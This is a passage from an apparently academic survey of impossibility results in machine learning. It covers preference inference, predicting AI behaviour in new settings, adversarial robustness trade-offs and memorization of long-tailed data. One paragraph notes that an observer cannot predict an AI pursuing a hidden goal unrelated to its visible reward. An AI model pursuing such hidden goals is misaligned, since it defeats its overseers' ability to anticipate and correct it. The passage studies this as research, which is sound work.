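In practice engineers assume a planner, usually some version of the noisy-choice rule with a positive b. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability And Misspecification In Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, argue that such an assumption is unavoidable and that no simple one can fully capture how human behaviour depends on preferences. Every usable model is therefore misspecified, meaning wrong to some degree, and even a tiny error can ruin the inference.

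Suppose a shopper slightly prefers B and would choose it 50.1 percent of the time, but also has a faint tendency to take whatever is listed first. If A is listed first, and this adds 0.2 percentage points to its share, the shopper chooses A 50.1 percent of the time. An observer who doesn't account for the tendency will infer the wrong preference. Even a smaller tendency can cause this mistake if the choices are close enough to even. The mistake can matter because, if the observer doesn't know how consistently a person's choices follow their preferences, an even split can come from someone who hardly cares or from someone who cares a lot but chooses almost at random.

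The term Φ(s) − γE[Φ(s′)] can turn a small error about discounting into a large error about what a person wants. Suppose a person's discount factor is 0.99, and an assistant that plans on their behalf assumes 0.98. Adding Φ(s) − 0.99E[Φ(s′)] to the person's reward leaves their behaviour unchanged. In the assistant's calculation, however, the added terms don't fully cancel, and each situation after the first contributes an extra −0.01Φ. This remainder can outweigh everything else the person wants, because behaviour sets no limit on the size of Φ. For the same reason, any error in the discount factor, however small, can have this effect. So can a small error about how actions lead from one situation to the next.

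These are worst cases too, and an observer who knows that a person's rewards are of moderate size can bound the damage. But the observer cannot learn that from the policy alone. Common human errors are also systematic, as Armstrong and Mindermann note, so they do not average out like noise. A person who repeatedly makes the same mistake looks like someone who wants its result. Some of these mistakes disappear as people gain experience. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) studies an observer who watches someone still learning to act well. It proves guarantees for some inference methods and shows that in other cases no guarantee is possible.

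### Predicting choices in new situations

A program may not need to know what someone wants if it can predict what they will do. In *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025) studied such prediction for AI systems, under assumptions that favour the observer. The observer can see the system's reward. The system always chooses what it expects to be best, and its beliefs about the effects of its actions are correct in the environment where the observer watches it. But the observer can't see what the system believes about other environments.

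The main example is a medical AI that chooses between two treatments. Two patients in five have good blood pressure. Treatment 1 works for all of these patients and treatment 0 for half of them. Then a second drug gives everyone good blood pressure. The observations don't determine which treatment the AI will now choose, because different sets of beliefs fit them equally well. One set implies that treatment 1 will now work for 80 percent of patients and treatment 0 for 20 percent, while another implies 40 percent for treatment 1 and 80 percent for treatment 0.

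The observations still limit how well each treatment could work. The second drug changes nothing for the two in five patients whose blood pressure was already good, so their results still hold. For the other three in five, either treatment could succeed or fail. Treatment 1 must therefore work for between 40 and 100 percent of patients, and treatment 0 for between 20 and 80 percent. Because these ranges overlap, the observer cannot rule out either choice. If nine in ten patients had started with good blood pressure, the ranges would have been 90 to 100 percent and 45 to 55 percent, and the observer could have been sure that the AI would choose treatment 1.

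Bellot and colleagues proved that this comparison of ranges is exact for changes that fix some variable at a known value, meaning that any choice it fails to exclude would follow from some set of beliefs consistent with the data. Observations from several environments narrow the ranges. If the AI learns that something has changed but the observer does not know how, the observer cannot exclude any choice, however much past behaviour they have seen. The same is true if the AI pursues a hidden goal and the observer knows nothing about how that goal relates to the visible reward. Knowing how the two are correlated restores some limits, though wider ones.

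Prediction is therefore easiest where conditions stay close to those already observed, and many useful systems only need to predict behaviour in such conditions. Google, for example, has used inverse reinforcement learning to recommend routes to drivers similar to the ones whose trips it learned from. Rawat and Rust add that some predictions about new conditions are the same for every reward function that fits the data. But a program meant to help people do better than they do now, such as one that helps the smoker quit, has to distinguish what they want from the mistakes they make.

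### The assumptions people share

People often agree about what someone else wants. Armstrong and Mindermann accept this, but their theorem applies to human observers too. They conclude that people must share beliefs about which wants are likely and what counts as a mistake, and that nobody could have learned these beliefs from behaviour alone. They call them normative assumptions. A friend who sees the smoker light up and concludes that the smoker would rather quit is relying on such assumptions.

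Asking people what they want is a partial solution. *Provenance and Authorization in Autobiographical Language Models* lists reliable declarations of preference, experiments and justified assumptions among the things that can distinguish otherwise identical worlds. Speaking is also behaviour, though, and what people say may be unreliable because they can be insincere or mistaken about themselves. Still, the assumption that people usually mean what they say is weaker and easier to defend than a complete theory of their biases.

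Designers can still infer preferences despite the theorem, but they must add an assumption that the behaviour cannot confirm. Nobody would build a product on the anti-greedy planner, so the practical danger comes from plausible planners that are slightly wrong. User studies, covered in a later section, can measure how often such planners lead to wrong inferences about preferences.

The danger grows when the program can influence the behaviour it learns from. Armstrong and Mindermann give the example of a system that shows people manipulative advertisements, sees them buy the products, and concludes that they really like what they bought. The purchases fit equally well with the explanation that the advertisements overrode people's judgement without changing what they wanted. A system that assumes people are always rational will always accept the first explanation.

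## Theorems on accuracy and resistance to adversarial examples

An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately changed slightly so that a model gets it wrong. In 2013 two research groups showed that changes too small for a person to notice can alter how a classifier labels an image. Researchers usually limit the adversary to a fixed bound, such as a maximum change to each pixel. Standard accuracy is the share of unaltered inputs that a classifier gets right. Robust accuracy is the share it still gets right when an adversary may alter each input within the bound.

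The most successful defence is adversarial training, in which the model learns from adversarial examples made against it during training, but it usually lowers standard accuracy. In *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018) measured this drop on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten categories. The adversary could change each colour value by up to 8 steps on a scale from 0 to 255. Compared with ordinary training, adversarial training lowered standard accuracy from 92.2 to 79.6 percent and raised robust accuracy from zero to 41.9 percent.

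Theorists have proposed several explanations for such figures. Some theorems describe a conflict between accuracy and robustness that no amount of data removes. Others show that robustness requires more data or larger models, and a few imply that adversarial examples are inevitable in high-dimensional spaces. People often conflate these claims, which rest on different assumptions about the data.

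### When accuracy depends on fragile features

Tsipras and colleagues proved that accuracy and robustness conflict in a simple model. Each input has a label, +1 or −1. One strong feature equals the label with probability p, say 95 percent, and has the opposite sign otherwise. There are also many weak features, each equal to η times the label plus noise with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. With 10,000 weak features and η = 0.03, a single weak feature predicts the label barely better than chance, but the sign of their average matches the label more than 99 percent of the time because averaging cancels most of the noise.

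Now let an adversary shift every feature by up to 2η, or 0.06. This is too little to flip the strong feature, but it moves the average of each weak feature from 0.03 to −0.03 or the reverse. The weak features then look exactly as they would if the label were the opposite one, and a classifier that relies on them is almost always wrong. The theorem states that any classifier with a standard accuracy of 1 − δ has a robust accuracy of at most

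[p/(1 − p)] × δ.

For p = 0.95, a classifier with 99 percent standard accuracy has at most 19 percent robust accuracy, and one with 96 percent standard accuracy has at most 76 percent robust accuracy. A classifier that uses only the strong feature has 95 percent standard accuracy and 95 percent robust accuracy.

This happens because some inputs have strong and weak features that point to opposite labels. Without an adversary, these make up about 5 percent of inputs, and the weak features are right. Under attack, they make up about 95 percent, and the strong feature is right. The classifier cannot tell the two situations apart because the adversary makes the inputs look identical. To be 99 percent accurate without an adversary, it can follow the strong feature on at most a fifth of these inputs, since a fifth of 5 percent is a 1 percent error rate. Under attack, it is then right on at most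 a fifth of 95 percent, or 19 percent. More data would not help, because the proof holds even for a designer who knows the distribution exactly.

Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, gave a more general way to describe the problem:

robust error = natural error + boundary error.

Natural error is the share of unaltered inputs that the classifier gets wrong. Boundary error is the share that it gets right but that an adversary can push across the decision boundary. Robust error is the sum of the two for all classifiers and all data, so the equation does not by itself imply a conflict, which arises only where lowering one term raises the other.

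Zhang and colleagues give an example in which the most accurate classifier is the least robust. The inputs lie on a line divided into strips, each as wide as the largest change the adversary can make to an input, and the labels alternate from strip to strip. A classifier that follows the strips makes no errors on unaltered inputs, but the adversary can fool it on every input. A classifier that always answers "positive" is wrong half the time, with or without an adversary.

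In this example, moving a point into the next strip also changes its correct label, but Zhang and colleagues still expect the classifier to give the old label. *Empirically Measuring Concentration* (Mahloujifar and colleagues, 2019) instead compares the classifier's answer with the correct label of the altered input. By that definition, the classifier that follows the strips makes no errors. The two definitions agree when no permitted change alters the correct label, as researchers usually assume for images.

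### Whether images force a conflict

If images of different classes are far enough apart, an accurate and robust classifier must exist. The distance between two images is the largest difference between their corresponding pixel values, on a scale from 0 to 1. *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness* (Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues, 2020) measured these distances in four image datasets.

| Dataset | Usual permitted change | Smallest distance between training images of different classes |
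|---|---|---|
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 0.1 | 0.737 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.031 | 0.212 |
| SVHN (house numbers) | 0.031 | 0.094 |
| Restricted ImageNet (animal photographs) | 0.005 | 0.180 |

The last two rows leave out a few duplicated or very noisy images. In every row, the distance is more than twice the permitted change. An altered image would therefore still be closer to its own class than to any other, so a classifier that assigns each image to the nearest class would be perfectly accurate and robust on these images. Tsipras and colleagues' model lacks this separation, since its noise has no upper limit and inputs with opposite labels can be arbitrarily close. Yang and colleagues concluded that the conflict between accuracy and robustness is not intrinsic to image classification.

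This conclusion is stronger than the measurements support. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that they measured a sample of images and not the whole distribution. A sample from Tsipras and colleagues' model would pass the same test. With 10,000 weak features, two inputs with opposite labels practically always differ by more than 4 in at least one feature, which is over sixty times the permitted change of 0.06. Some classifier would therefore be accurate and robust on the whole sample, yet the theorem would still rule out a classifier that is both on new inputs. The separation of image classes shows that accuracy and robustness can both be achieved on the images in these datasets, but it doesn't show whether accuracy on new images depends on features that an adversary can reverse.

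Experiments suggest that raising a classifier's standard accuracy sometimes lowers its accuracy on adversarial examples. Tsipras and colleagues trained linear classifiers to distinguish handwritten fives from sevens. As they let the classifier use more pixels that were only weakly correlated with the label, its standard accuracy rose and its accuracy on adversarial examples fell.

Other experiments suggest that the training methods contribute to the trade-off. Yang and colleagues added dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network during training, to TRADES, a method that Zhang and colleagues had based on their equation. On SVHN, standard accuracy rose from 91.9 to 94.1 percent and robust accuracy from 54.4 to 62.4 percent. Because both rose, the original method had not reached the best possible trade-off.

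The cause of the trade-off is still in dispute. Wang and Liu (2025), in *Failure Cases Are Better Learned But Boundary Says Sorry*, found that attacks changed the output scores of an adversarially trained network less when they succeeded than when they failed. Wang and Liu infer that adversarial training suppresses the network's response to altered inputs too strongly, which misplaces the decision boundary. Wang, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Alignment*, found that weakening the training attacks on images near the boundary could raise standard accuracy with almost no change in robust accuracy. Both teams built methods with better trade-offs than earlier ones. These results show that earlier methods lost more accuracy than necessary, but they don't show that the loss can be eliminated.

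### The extra data that robustness requires

Robustness can require more training data even when it does not conflict with accuracy. Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data*, studied a model in which two classes form round clouds of points with opposite centres. They set the noise so that a single labelled example is enough to learn a classifier with 99 percent standard accuracy. For a robust classifier, the number of examples must grow roughly as ε²√d, where d is the number of features and ε is the permitted change to each. This holds for every learning method, up to a logarithmic factor.

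Suppose each of 10,000 features averages +1 in one class and −1 in the other, with noise of standard deviation 4. A simple classifier takes one example from the +1 class, uses its features as weights, and labels a new input by the sign of the weighted sum. The signal contributes about 10,000 to this sum. The noise mostly cancels, leaving an error of about 1,600, so the classifier is almost always right.

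An adversary who may change each feature by 0.5 can push the sum the wrong way with every change. Because the weights are mostly noise and much too large, these changes add up to about 16,000 and exceed the signal. If the classifier averages ten examples, the noise in the weights shrinks, and the adversary can subtract only about 6,500. The classifier then labels nearly every input correctly despite the attack. With enough data, the same classifier is both accurate and robust, so the two goals do not permanently conflict in this model.

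The number of extra examples needed for robustness also depends on the kind of data. Schmidt and colleagues studied a second model in which every feature is either +1 or −1. Linear classifiers again need many more examples to become robust. But a classifier that first rounds each feature to the nearer of the two values removes small changes, so one example is again enough. Most pixels in MNIST are nearly black or nearly white, and adding a rounding step greatly reduced the data needed for robustness on that dataset.

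On CIFAR-10, their adversarially trained network fitted almost all of the training images even under attack, but its robust test accuracy was only 47 percent. This suggests a shortage of data, since the network could represent a robust solution for the training images. *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification* (2024) also identifies generalization as the difficulty in learning robust classifiers, and stresses the amount of training data. The extra examples may not need labels. Wang, Ye and colleagues proved that in Schmidt and colleagues' cloud model, about √d unlabelled examples can close the gap.

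### The extra parameters that smoothness requires

A robust model may also have to be larger. Bubeck and Sellke (2021), in *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry*, measured robustness by the Lipschitz constant L, the greatest rate at which a model's output changes as its input changes. Consider a model with k adjustable numbers, called parameters, that fits n training examples with d features each. Under the theorem's conditions, and up to constants and logarithmic factors,

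L ≥ √(nd/k).

About n parameters are enough to fit n examples, just as n equations generally need n unknowns. Keeping L small takes about nd parameters, or d times as many.

The theorem assumes that the labels contain some noise and that the model fits the training data closely enough to fit part of that noise. It also assumes isoperimetry, which means that any smooth function takes nearly the same value on almost all inputs. The probability that one fixed smooth function matches n noisy labels is therefore at most about exp(−nd/L²). A model with k parameters can represent roughly exp(k) substantially different functions, so one of them is likely to fit only if k is at least about nd/L², which is the same inequality rearranged.

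Bubeck and Sellke compared the law with earlier experiments on MNIST, in a discussion they call "highly speculative". They guessed that the images, which have 784 pixels each, effectively vary along only 15 to 150 dimensions. With 60,000 training images, the law then requires one to ten million parameters. In the experiments, robust accuracy jumped from about 10 to 90 percent at around 200,000 parameters and reached about 95 percent at three million. The law's estimate is closer to these results than the 10,000 or so parameters suggested by the usual rule of one per equation, but the guess about dimensions covers such a wide range that the agreement is weak evidence.

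The law does not apply if a designer stops training before the model fits the noise, or if the data fail the isoperimetry condition. For arbitrary distributions, *A Law of Robustness beyond Isoperimetry* (2022) proves a bound that is smaller by a factor of √d, so about n parameters may be enough for a smooth fit. But the law also holds for measures of error other than the one Bubeck and Sellke used. *Does Order Matter* (2026) describes an extension by Das and colleagues to a broad family of error measures, including common ones for classification.

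The Lipschitz constant L also measures the model's worst-case steepness over all inputs. A model can be very steep in a few tiny regions and flat almost everywhere else, so a large L does not imply low robust accuracy on typical inputs.

### Inevitability from geometry

The most pessimistic theorems rely on the fact that, in many dimensions, a fairly small region can be close to almost all points. Half the surface of an ordinary ball of radius 1, plus all surface points within 0.1 of that half, makes up 55 percent of the surface, but in 1,000 dimensions the same construction makes up more than 99 percent. A distribution is called concentrated if every region holding a noticeable share of it, such as 1 percent, is close to almost all the rest.

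If a classifier gets even a small share of inputs wrong, almost every input is close to one that it gets wrong. Justin Gilmer and colleagues proved this for inputs spread evenly over a sphere, and *The Curse of Concentration in Robust Learning* (2018) extended the result to all concentrated distributions. For example, suppose inputs have 10,000 independent, normally distributed features with a standard deviation of 1, so that a typical input has a length of about 100. If a classifier errs on 1 percent of these inputs, at least 99 percent lie within a distance of 4.7 of an error. More data or a larger model helps only if it lowers the error rate, and only a classifier with no errors avoids the problem completely. *Computational Concentration of Measure* (2019) gives attacks that find these nearby errors in a feasible amount of time when the features are independent.

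Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Are adversarial examples inevitable?*, proved a version for images with pixel values between 0 and 1. It uses a number U, the greatest density of a class's images relative to random static. For any class that the classifier assigns to at most half of all possible images, the share of its images that the classifier gets wrong, or that an adversary can make it get wrong with a change of length ε, is at least

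1 − U × exp(−2πε²)/(2πε).

For random static, U is 1, and a change of length 1 is enough for more than 99.9 percent of images. That change is small, since two images the size of those in CIFAR-10 can be up to 55 apart. But neighbouring pixels in real images are strongly correlated, so U can be enormous, in which case the formula may not give any guarantee.

Shafahi and colleagues also showed that adding dimensions does not by itself make a classifier easier to fool. If every pixel of a digit becomes a two-by-two block of identical pixels, the image has four times as many dimensions. The Euclidean length of the change needed to fool the best classifier doubles, but so does that of the image, so the relative size of the change stays the same. They called the question of whether adversarial examples are inevitable "ill-posed", because the answer depends on the data, the strength of the adversary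 and the measure of distance.

These theorems matter for image classifiers only if image datasets are concentrated enough, which has to be measured. Mahloujifar, Zhang and colleagues developed a way to estimate concentration from samples and found that, in most settings, concentration allowed much higher robustness than the best models had. Prescott, Zhang and Evans refined the estimate in *Improved Estimation of Concentration Under ℓp-Norm Distance Metrics Using Half Spaces* (2021). For CIFAR-10 and a permitted change of 8/255, they found that concentration allows a robust accuracy above 93 percent, compared with an earlier estimate of about 82 percent. They concluded that concentration is not the main cause of vulnerability on such benchmarks. Their method shows only that errors could be arranged so that most images are safe, and it is possible that no training method can find a classifier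 with that arrangement.

Some newer theorems make assumptions about the network instead of the data. *Existence of Adversarial Examples for Random Convolutional Networks via Isoperimetric Inequalities* (2025) proves that several kinds of image-processing network with random weights have adversarial examples. Since training changes the weights, the result does not show that trained networks must have adversarial examples.

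### Predictions that experiments can test

The theorems differ most in what they predict as training sets and models grow.

| Theorem | Assumption about the data | Prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Tsipras and colleagues | The last few points of accuracy depend on features that the adversary can reverse | Robust models remain less accurate on unaltered inputs, however much data they have |
| Schmidt and colleagues | Individual features are noisy, and rounding cannot remove small changes | Robust accuracy keeps rising with more data after standard accuracy has levelled off |
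| Bubeck and Sellke | The data satisfy isoperimetry and the labels are noisy | Below a certain size, models that closely fit the training data cannot be smooth |
| Gilmer, Shafahi, Mahloujifar and their colleagues | The inputs are concentrated | Any classifier with a noticeable error rate is vulnerable on nearly all inputs |

Prescott and colleagues' measurements are evidence against the last prediction for image benchmarks. The others can be true of the same dataset, so a drop in standard accuracy after adversarial training does not by itself support one over another. Tsipras and colleagues varied the size of the training set and found that adversarial training sometimes raised standard accuracy when there were few examples, especially on MNIST, but lowered it when they used all the data. This fits their theorem better than a shortage of data alone, though their datasets were small. A stronger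 test would use enough data for a model to be as robust on new images as on its training images. If its standard accuracy were still lower than that of a normally trained model of the same size, fragile features would be the more likely explanation.

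## Why learning rare cases requires memorizing them

Accurate models often fit nearly every example in their training data, including odd and mislabelled ones. Feldman (2019) noted in *Does Learning Require Memorization?* that deep learning typically reaches 95 to 100 percent accuracy on the training data of image and text benchmarks, even when its accuracy on test data is only 50 to 80 percent. The same methods can fit over 90 percent of ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, after researchers randomize all its labels. Random labels contain no pattern, so a model can fit them only by storing them.

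This was a puzzle because such close fitting goes against classical theory. Fitting a mislabelled photograph doesn't seem to help a model classify other photographs, so designers use regularization, which penalizes complexity and makes a model less likely to fit single examples. Some theorists had shown that perfect fitting can be harmless, but in the problems they studied, other methods did just as well without it. Their results therefore did not explain why the best models on many benchmarks fit all their training data. Feldman's explanation is that when data contain many rare kinds of case, a learner must memorize to come close to the best possible accuracy.

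### A definition of memorization

A model can label a training example correctly without having memorized it, because similar examples may be enough to get it right. Feldman's definition therefore compares training with and without the example. Let A be a training method, S a training set, and xᵢ an example in S with label yᵢ. The memorization of that label is

mem(A, S, i) = P(a model trained on S labels xᵢ as yᵢ) − P(a model trained on S without example i labels xᵢ as yᵢ).

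A model might have a 99 percent chance of correctly labeling an ordinary photograph of a dog whether or not that photograph was in its training data, so the difference is zero. For a strange photograph, the chance might be 95 percent with the photograph in the training data and 10 percent without it, a difference of 85 percentage points. Feldman treats a label as memorized when the difference exceeds some fixed value, such as 50 points.

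Averaged over the training set, the first probability is the model's training accuracy. The second is its accuracy on new examples, since an example left out of training is new to the model. The average memorization is therefore almost exactly the gap between training and test accuracy. A model with 100 percent accuracy in training and 70 percent on the test set has an average memorization of 0.3. The benchmark figures therefore imply that models memorize many labels, but they don't show that models need to do so.

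### Rare types and one-offs

Feldman models data as a mixture of many types, which he calls subpopulations. Photographs of birds, for example, vary by species, angle and lighting. Every member of a type has the same label, and each type has a frequency α, its share of all inputs. The learner does not know these frequencies. At most it knows a prior, which is a list of possible frequencies. Each type is assigned a frequency at random from this list, and the assigned frequencies are then rescaled to add up to one. The learner can't reliably predict a type's label from the labels of other types.

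In a training set of n examples, some types appear exactly once. Feldman calls the examples of these types singletons. A singleton's type may have a frequency of about 1/n, in which case it will probably appear again among the next n inputs, or it may be so rare that it will practically never recur. Memorizing the label is useful only in the first case, but the learner can't tell from a single example which case applies.

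The learner can still work out a singleton's expected frequency. A type with frequency α appears exactly once with probability nα(1 − α)ⁿ⁻¹. Weighting each possible frequency by this probability gives

τ₁ = E[α²(1 − α)ⁿ⁻¹] / E[α(1 − α)ⁿ⁻¹],

where E is the average over possible frequencies. Feldman proved that for every learning method,

expected error ≥ lowest achievable error + τ₁ × expected number of singletons the model gets wrong.

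The lowest achievable error is the error of the best method trained on the same data. The proof multiplies each type's frequency by the chance that the model mislabels it, then sums over all types. Labels give no information about frequencies in this setting, so each mislabelled singleton adds τ₁ to the expected error. The best method labels every singleton correctly and gives every unseen type its most likely label.

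Suppose a training set has 10,000 examples, of which 2,000 are singletons. Half of these come from types that each make up 1 in 10,000 inputs, and the other half are one-offs. The expected frequency of a singleton's type is then 1 in 20,000, so the 2,000 types together make up 10 percent of future inputs. If there are two equally likely labels and the learner guesses instead of memorizing, it gets half of these inputs wrong and loses 5 percentage points of accuracy. If it memorizes a random half of the singletons, it loses 2.5 points. To lose nothing, it has to memorize all 2,000, although half of them will never help.

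The same reasoning applies to mislabelled examples. If 80 percent of the singletons have the correct label, a learner that memorizes them all is right on 80 percent of later inputs of these types, compared with 50 percent for guessing. Not memorizing then lowers overall accuracy by 3 points, so the best strategy is to memorize all the labels, including the 400 wrong ones. When a type has many examples, a learner can detect a wrong label by comparing it with the others, and memorizing it can do harm. Feldman argues that the mislabelled examples in most benchmarks are mainly atypical, which explains why successful methods fit them.

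Extending the theorem to real photographs requires another assumption, because no two photographs are identical. Someone could program an accurate model to give wrong answers for the exact photographs it trained on, and it would fit none of its training data but still be just as accurate on new photographs. Feldman rules this out by assuming that a model's answer on one member of a type tends to carry over to the others. The assumption holds for methods that copy the label of the nearest training example, if the types form well-separated clusters. Feldman also proved it for some linear classifiers with many features, but only argued by analogy that it holds for neural networks.

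### Why the tail matters

Not memorizing increases error substantially only if types with frequencies near 1/n make up a substantial share of the data. Much more common types appear many times in the training set, and much rarer ones hardly ever recur. If all 2,000 singletons in the example came from types with a frequency of one in a billion, guessing their labels would cause about one error per million inputs. If the data consisted of a hundred equally common types, each would appear about a hundred times and there would be practically no singletons. Feldman proved that τ₁ is at least proportional to 1/n when types near that frequency make up a substantial share of the data, and negligible when no types have frequencies within a wide enough range around 1/n.

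Data are long-tailed when many types of case each appear only once or a few times. A standard example is the Zipf distribution, in which the frequency of the i-th most common type is proportional to 1/i. Feldman calculated that with 50,000 such types and 50,000 training examples, about 17 percent of the examples are singletons, the only examples of their type in the training set. The expected frequency of a singleton's type is 0.47/n, where n is the number of training examples. With ten equally common labels, failing to fit the singletons adds about 7 percentage points of error to an unavoidable error of about 15 percent. *Long-Tail Theory under Gaussian Mixtures* (Bolatov et al., 2023) found the same dependence in another model of data, where a nonlinear classifier that could memorize had less advantage over a linear one as the tail became shorter.

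More data reduces the accuracy lost by limiting memorization when it adds examples of the same types. Feldman considered a method whose memorization of any label is at most 0.5, again with ten labels and a Zipf distribution. With 5,000 types, this limit lowers accuracy by 3.5 points at 10,000 examples and 1.5 points at 50,000. But with 25,000 types, it still lowers accuracy by 3.1 points at 50,000 examples. A dataset that grows by covering new subjects will therefore keep acquiring singletons. A larger model does not avoid the problem, because the training data do not show which singletons will recur.

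Feldman's model may understate the value of memorization because it treats types separately. Zhou, Ma and Ge (2025), in *Memorizing Long-tail Data Can Help Generalization Through Composition*, proved in a linear setting that memorizing rare features can help a model make correct predictions about combinations of those features that were absent from the training data.

### The conflict with privacy

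Differential privacy protects people by limiting how much any one record can affect a trained model. Changing one record can multiply the probability of any result by at most e^ε, apart from a small allowance that the calculations below ignore. A smaller ε means stronger privacy, and at ε = 0 the model can learn nothing from the record.

This guarantee conflicts with fitting singletons, because a singleton's record is the learner's only source for its label. Suppose there are ten equally likely labels. A model trained without the record is right 10 percent of the time, and a private model can be right at most e^ε times as often, which is 27 percent of the time for ε = 1. In the example with 2,000 singletons, where the singletons' types make up 10 percent of future inputs, a private learner would be at least 7.3 percentage points less accurate than one that memorizes.

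The bound applies to every private training method, even one that protects only the labels and reveals only a single prediction. However, it loosens as the privacy guarantee weakens. With ten labels, it imposes no limit once ε reaches about 2.3, since e^ε times 10 percent is then 100 percent.

Limiting memorization reduces accuracy most for groups with few examples. Feldman describes a population in which one group supplies 50,000 training examples and another 10,000, each with 5,000 types in a Zipf distribution. Limiting memorization to 0.5 lowers accuracy by 1.5 points for the larger group and 3.5 points for the smaller one. Differential privacy with ε of about 1.8 produces the same losses in this calculation. Other techniques that limit memorization, such as compressing a model, can have a similar effect. Feldman suggests using different privacy settings for different groups if the gain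 in accuracy justifies the risk. But this would give the weakest protection to people in small groups, whose records may already be the easiest to recognize.

Zhang, Xie and colleagues studied how this loss arises in DP-SGD, the standard method of private training, in *Understanding the Impact of Differentially Private Training on Memorization of Long-Tailed Data* (2026). At each step, DP-SGD calculates how each example would change the model, clips any change above a maximum size, and adds random noise. Clipping weakens the influence of a rare example, and the noise disrupts what the model has learned from it. Zhang, Xie and colleagues proved that when a simple two-layer network is trained this way, its error on long-tailed examples is significantly larger than its overall error.

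Blocking memorization can hurt rare classes even when privacy is not the aim. *Random Label Prediction Heads for Studying Memorization in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) found that an image classifier trained with a penalty on memorization failed to learn classes with fewer than 80 examples, though its accuracy on larger classes sometimes improved.

### Retaining details irrelevant to the task

Feldman's theorem concerns labels. A classifier can memorize the label "bird" for an odd photograph without storing the photograph itself. In *When is Memorization of Irrelevant Training Data Necessary for High-Accuracy Learning?* (2020), Brown, Bun and colleagues proved the stronger result that, in some tasks, every learner close to the best possible accuracy must also retain a large amount of task-irrelevant information about its training examples.

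In one of these tasks, each example is a string of zeros and ones, and the learner must say which type it belongs to. Suppose the strings have 10,000 positions, and each type has fixed values at about 500 of them, with the rest random. The learner has seen and stored one string from each of 1,000 types. A new string from one of these types will match that type's stored string at about 5,250 positions, the 500 fixed ones and half of the rest. The closest of the other 999 stored strings will typically match at about 5,160 positions, so the learner can usually identify the type.

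The learner would need only the 500 fixed positions, but it cannot tell which they are from a single string. If it stores a random half of the positions to save space, the correct type matches at about 2,625 positions and the best of the other types at about 2,615, so the learner will often choose the wrong type. To stay accurate, it has to store the random values as well.

Brown and colleagues measured the information a trained model retains by how much it would reduce an observer's uncertainty about the training set, if the observer already knew the exact distribution of the data. Such an observer already knows everything relevant to the task, so the measure includes only information about the particular sample. In their tasks, with n examples of d bits each, this amount is at least a constant fraction of nd. In simplified language modelling, where the learner predicts the next symbol of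 a string, an accurate model must retain nearly everything about a large subset of its examples, including symbols corrupted by noise.

The theorem does not show that anyone could feasibly extract this information from a model. Brown and colleagues tested this separately by training simple classifiers on artificial data. By searching for inputs that a classifier assigned to a type with high confidence, they recovered on average over 97 percent of the singletons' bits. They point out that the examples a learner must memorize, unique records from small groups, are also the most likely to be sensitive.

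Their proof covers only types with a single example. *Trade-offs in Data Memorization via Strong Data Processing Inequalities* (Feldman, Kornowski and Lyu, 2025) extends the analysis to types with more examples. In its main problem, each type is a round cloud of points with d features, and the learner must distinguish members of the type from unrelated points. With n examples of a type, any accurate learner must retain at least about d/n bits of irrelevant information. For 10,000 features, this is on the order of 10,000 bits with one example and 1,000 bits with ten. The requirement falls because averaging examples removes some of their individual noise, so the learner can rely on fewer features.

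How quickly the required memorization falls depends on the task. In the task with fixed and random positions, each further example divides it by about four, because a position whose value changes between examples cannot be fixed. Simple learning methods come close to these lower bounds. A designer can therefore reduce memorization by collecting more examples of each type, but the types with the fewest examples will still account for most of it.

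### How far the results apply to language models

A language model is also a classifier, because it predicts the next word or word fragment from the preceding text. Feldman and colleagues argue that its internal representation places similar passages close together, which makes natural text resemble a mixture of clusters, many of them rare. If so, one of the many problems the model has to solve is recognizing a rare cluster from a few examples.

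This argument is plausible, but it does not prove that language models must memorize. Brown and colleagues assume that types are independent, which they call a significant simplification for natural language, though they expect weaker versions of their result to hold without that assumption. The survey *Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail* (2025) says it is unclear how far such theoretical settings apply to typical datasets.

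None of these theorems implies that a model must be able to repeat its training text word for word. A model can contain information about a passage in a form that no practical method can turn back into the passage. Whether text can be extracted also depends on the attack used. Feldman and colleagues note that minor changes to the training algorithm can greatly change measures based on extraction, and that these measures count useful facts, such as the capitals of countries, along with irrelevant details. The recovery of book text from released models, described in a later section, therefore does not directly test the long-tail theorem.

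Whether learning requires memorization also depends on how memorization is defined and on the kind of problem. *Tighter CMI-Based Generalization Bounds via Stochastic Projection and Quantization* (2025) considers stochastic convex optimization, in which a learner uses random samples to find the lowest point of a bowl-shaped error function. Earlier work showed that for some of these problems, every accurate algorithm memorizes its training data under at least one distribution. The 2025 paper proves that random projection and lossy compression can turn any such algorithm into one that does not memorize and performs comparably on new data. This is consistent with Feldman's theorem, which defines memorization differently and concerns labels that the learner cannot infer from other examples.

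## Limits on information and limits on computation

Some impossibility theorems apply because the information needed for a task is missing, and others because using the information would take too much computation. For example, a trained model can retain a passage of its training text that no practical method can recover. The ways around a theorem depend on which kind of limit it sets.

Suppose a woman picks two prime numbers and reveals only their sum, 186. They could be 89 and 97, or 7 and 179, and no computer can determine which. This is an information-theoretic limit. If she reveals the product instead, 8,633, only 89 and 97 fit, and a short search finds them. A 617-digit product of two primes also has only one pair of prime factors, but if she chose the primes well, the limit is computational, because no published method can find them in a feasible time.

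Someone who knows only the sum needs another fact to find the two primes, such as their difference, or an assumption about how they were chosen. Most theorems in the earlier sections describe limits on information like this one, including those on risk scores, on inferring preferences and on the number of examples that robustness requires. They hold however much computing power the designer has. Someone who knows the product has enough information to find the primes, but needs an easy case, a use for an approximate answer, or a better algorithm.

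The proofs differ too. Nobody has proved that NP-hard problems lack fast methods, so computational limits are usually conditional. The proof shows that if the task had a fast method, so would another task for which researchers have sought one for decades without success.

### Training a network with three nodes

In 1988 Avrim Blum and Ronald Rivest proved that training a neural network with only three units is NP-hard. Two hidden units feed one output unit. Each unit multiplies its inputs by adjustable weights, adds the results, and switches on if the total passes a threshold. The task is to decide whether some choice of weights makes the network label every example in a given set correctly.

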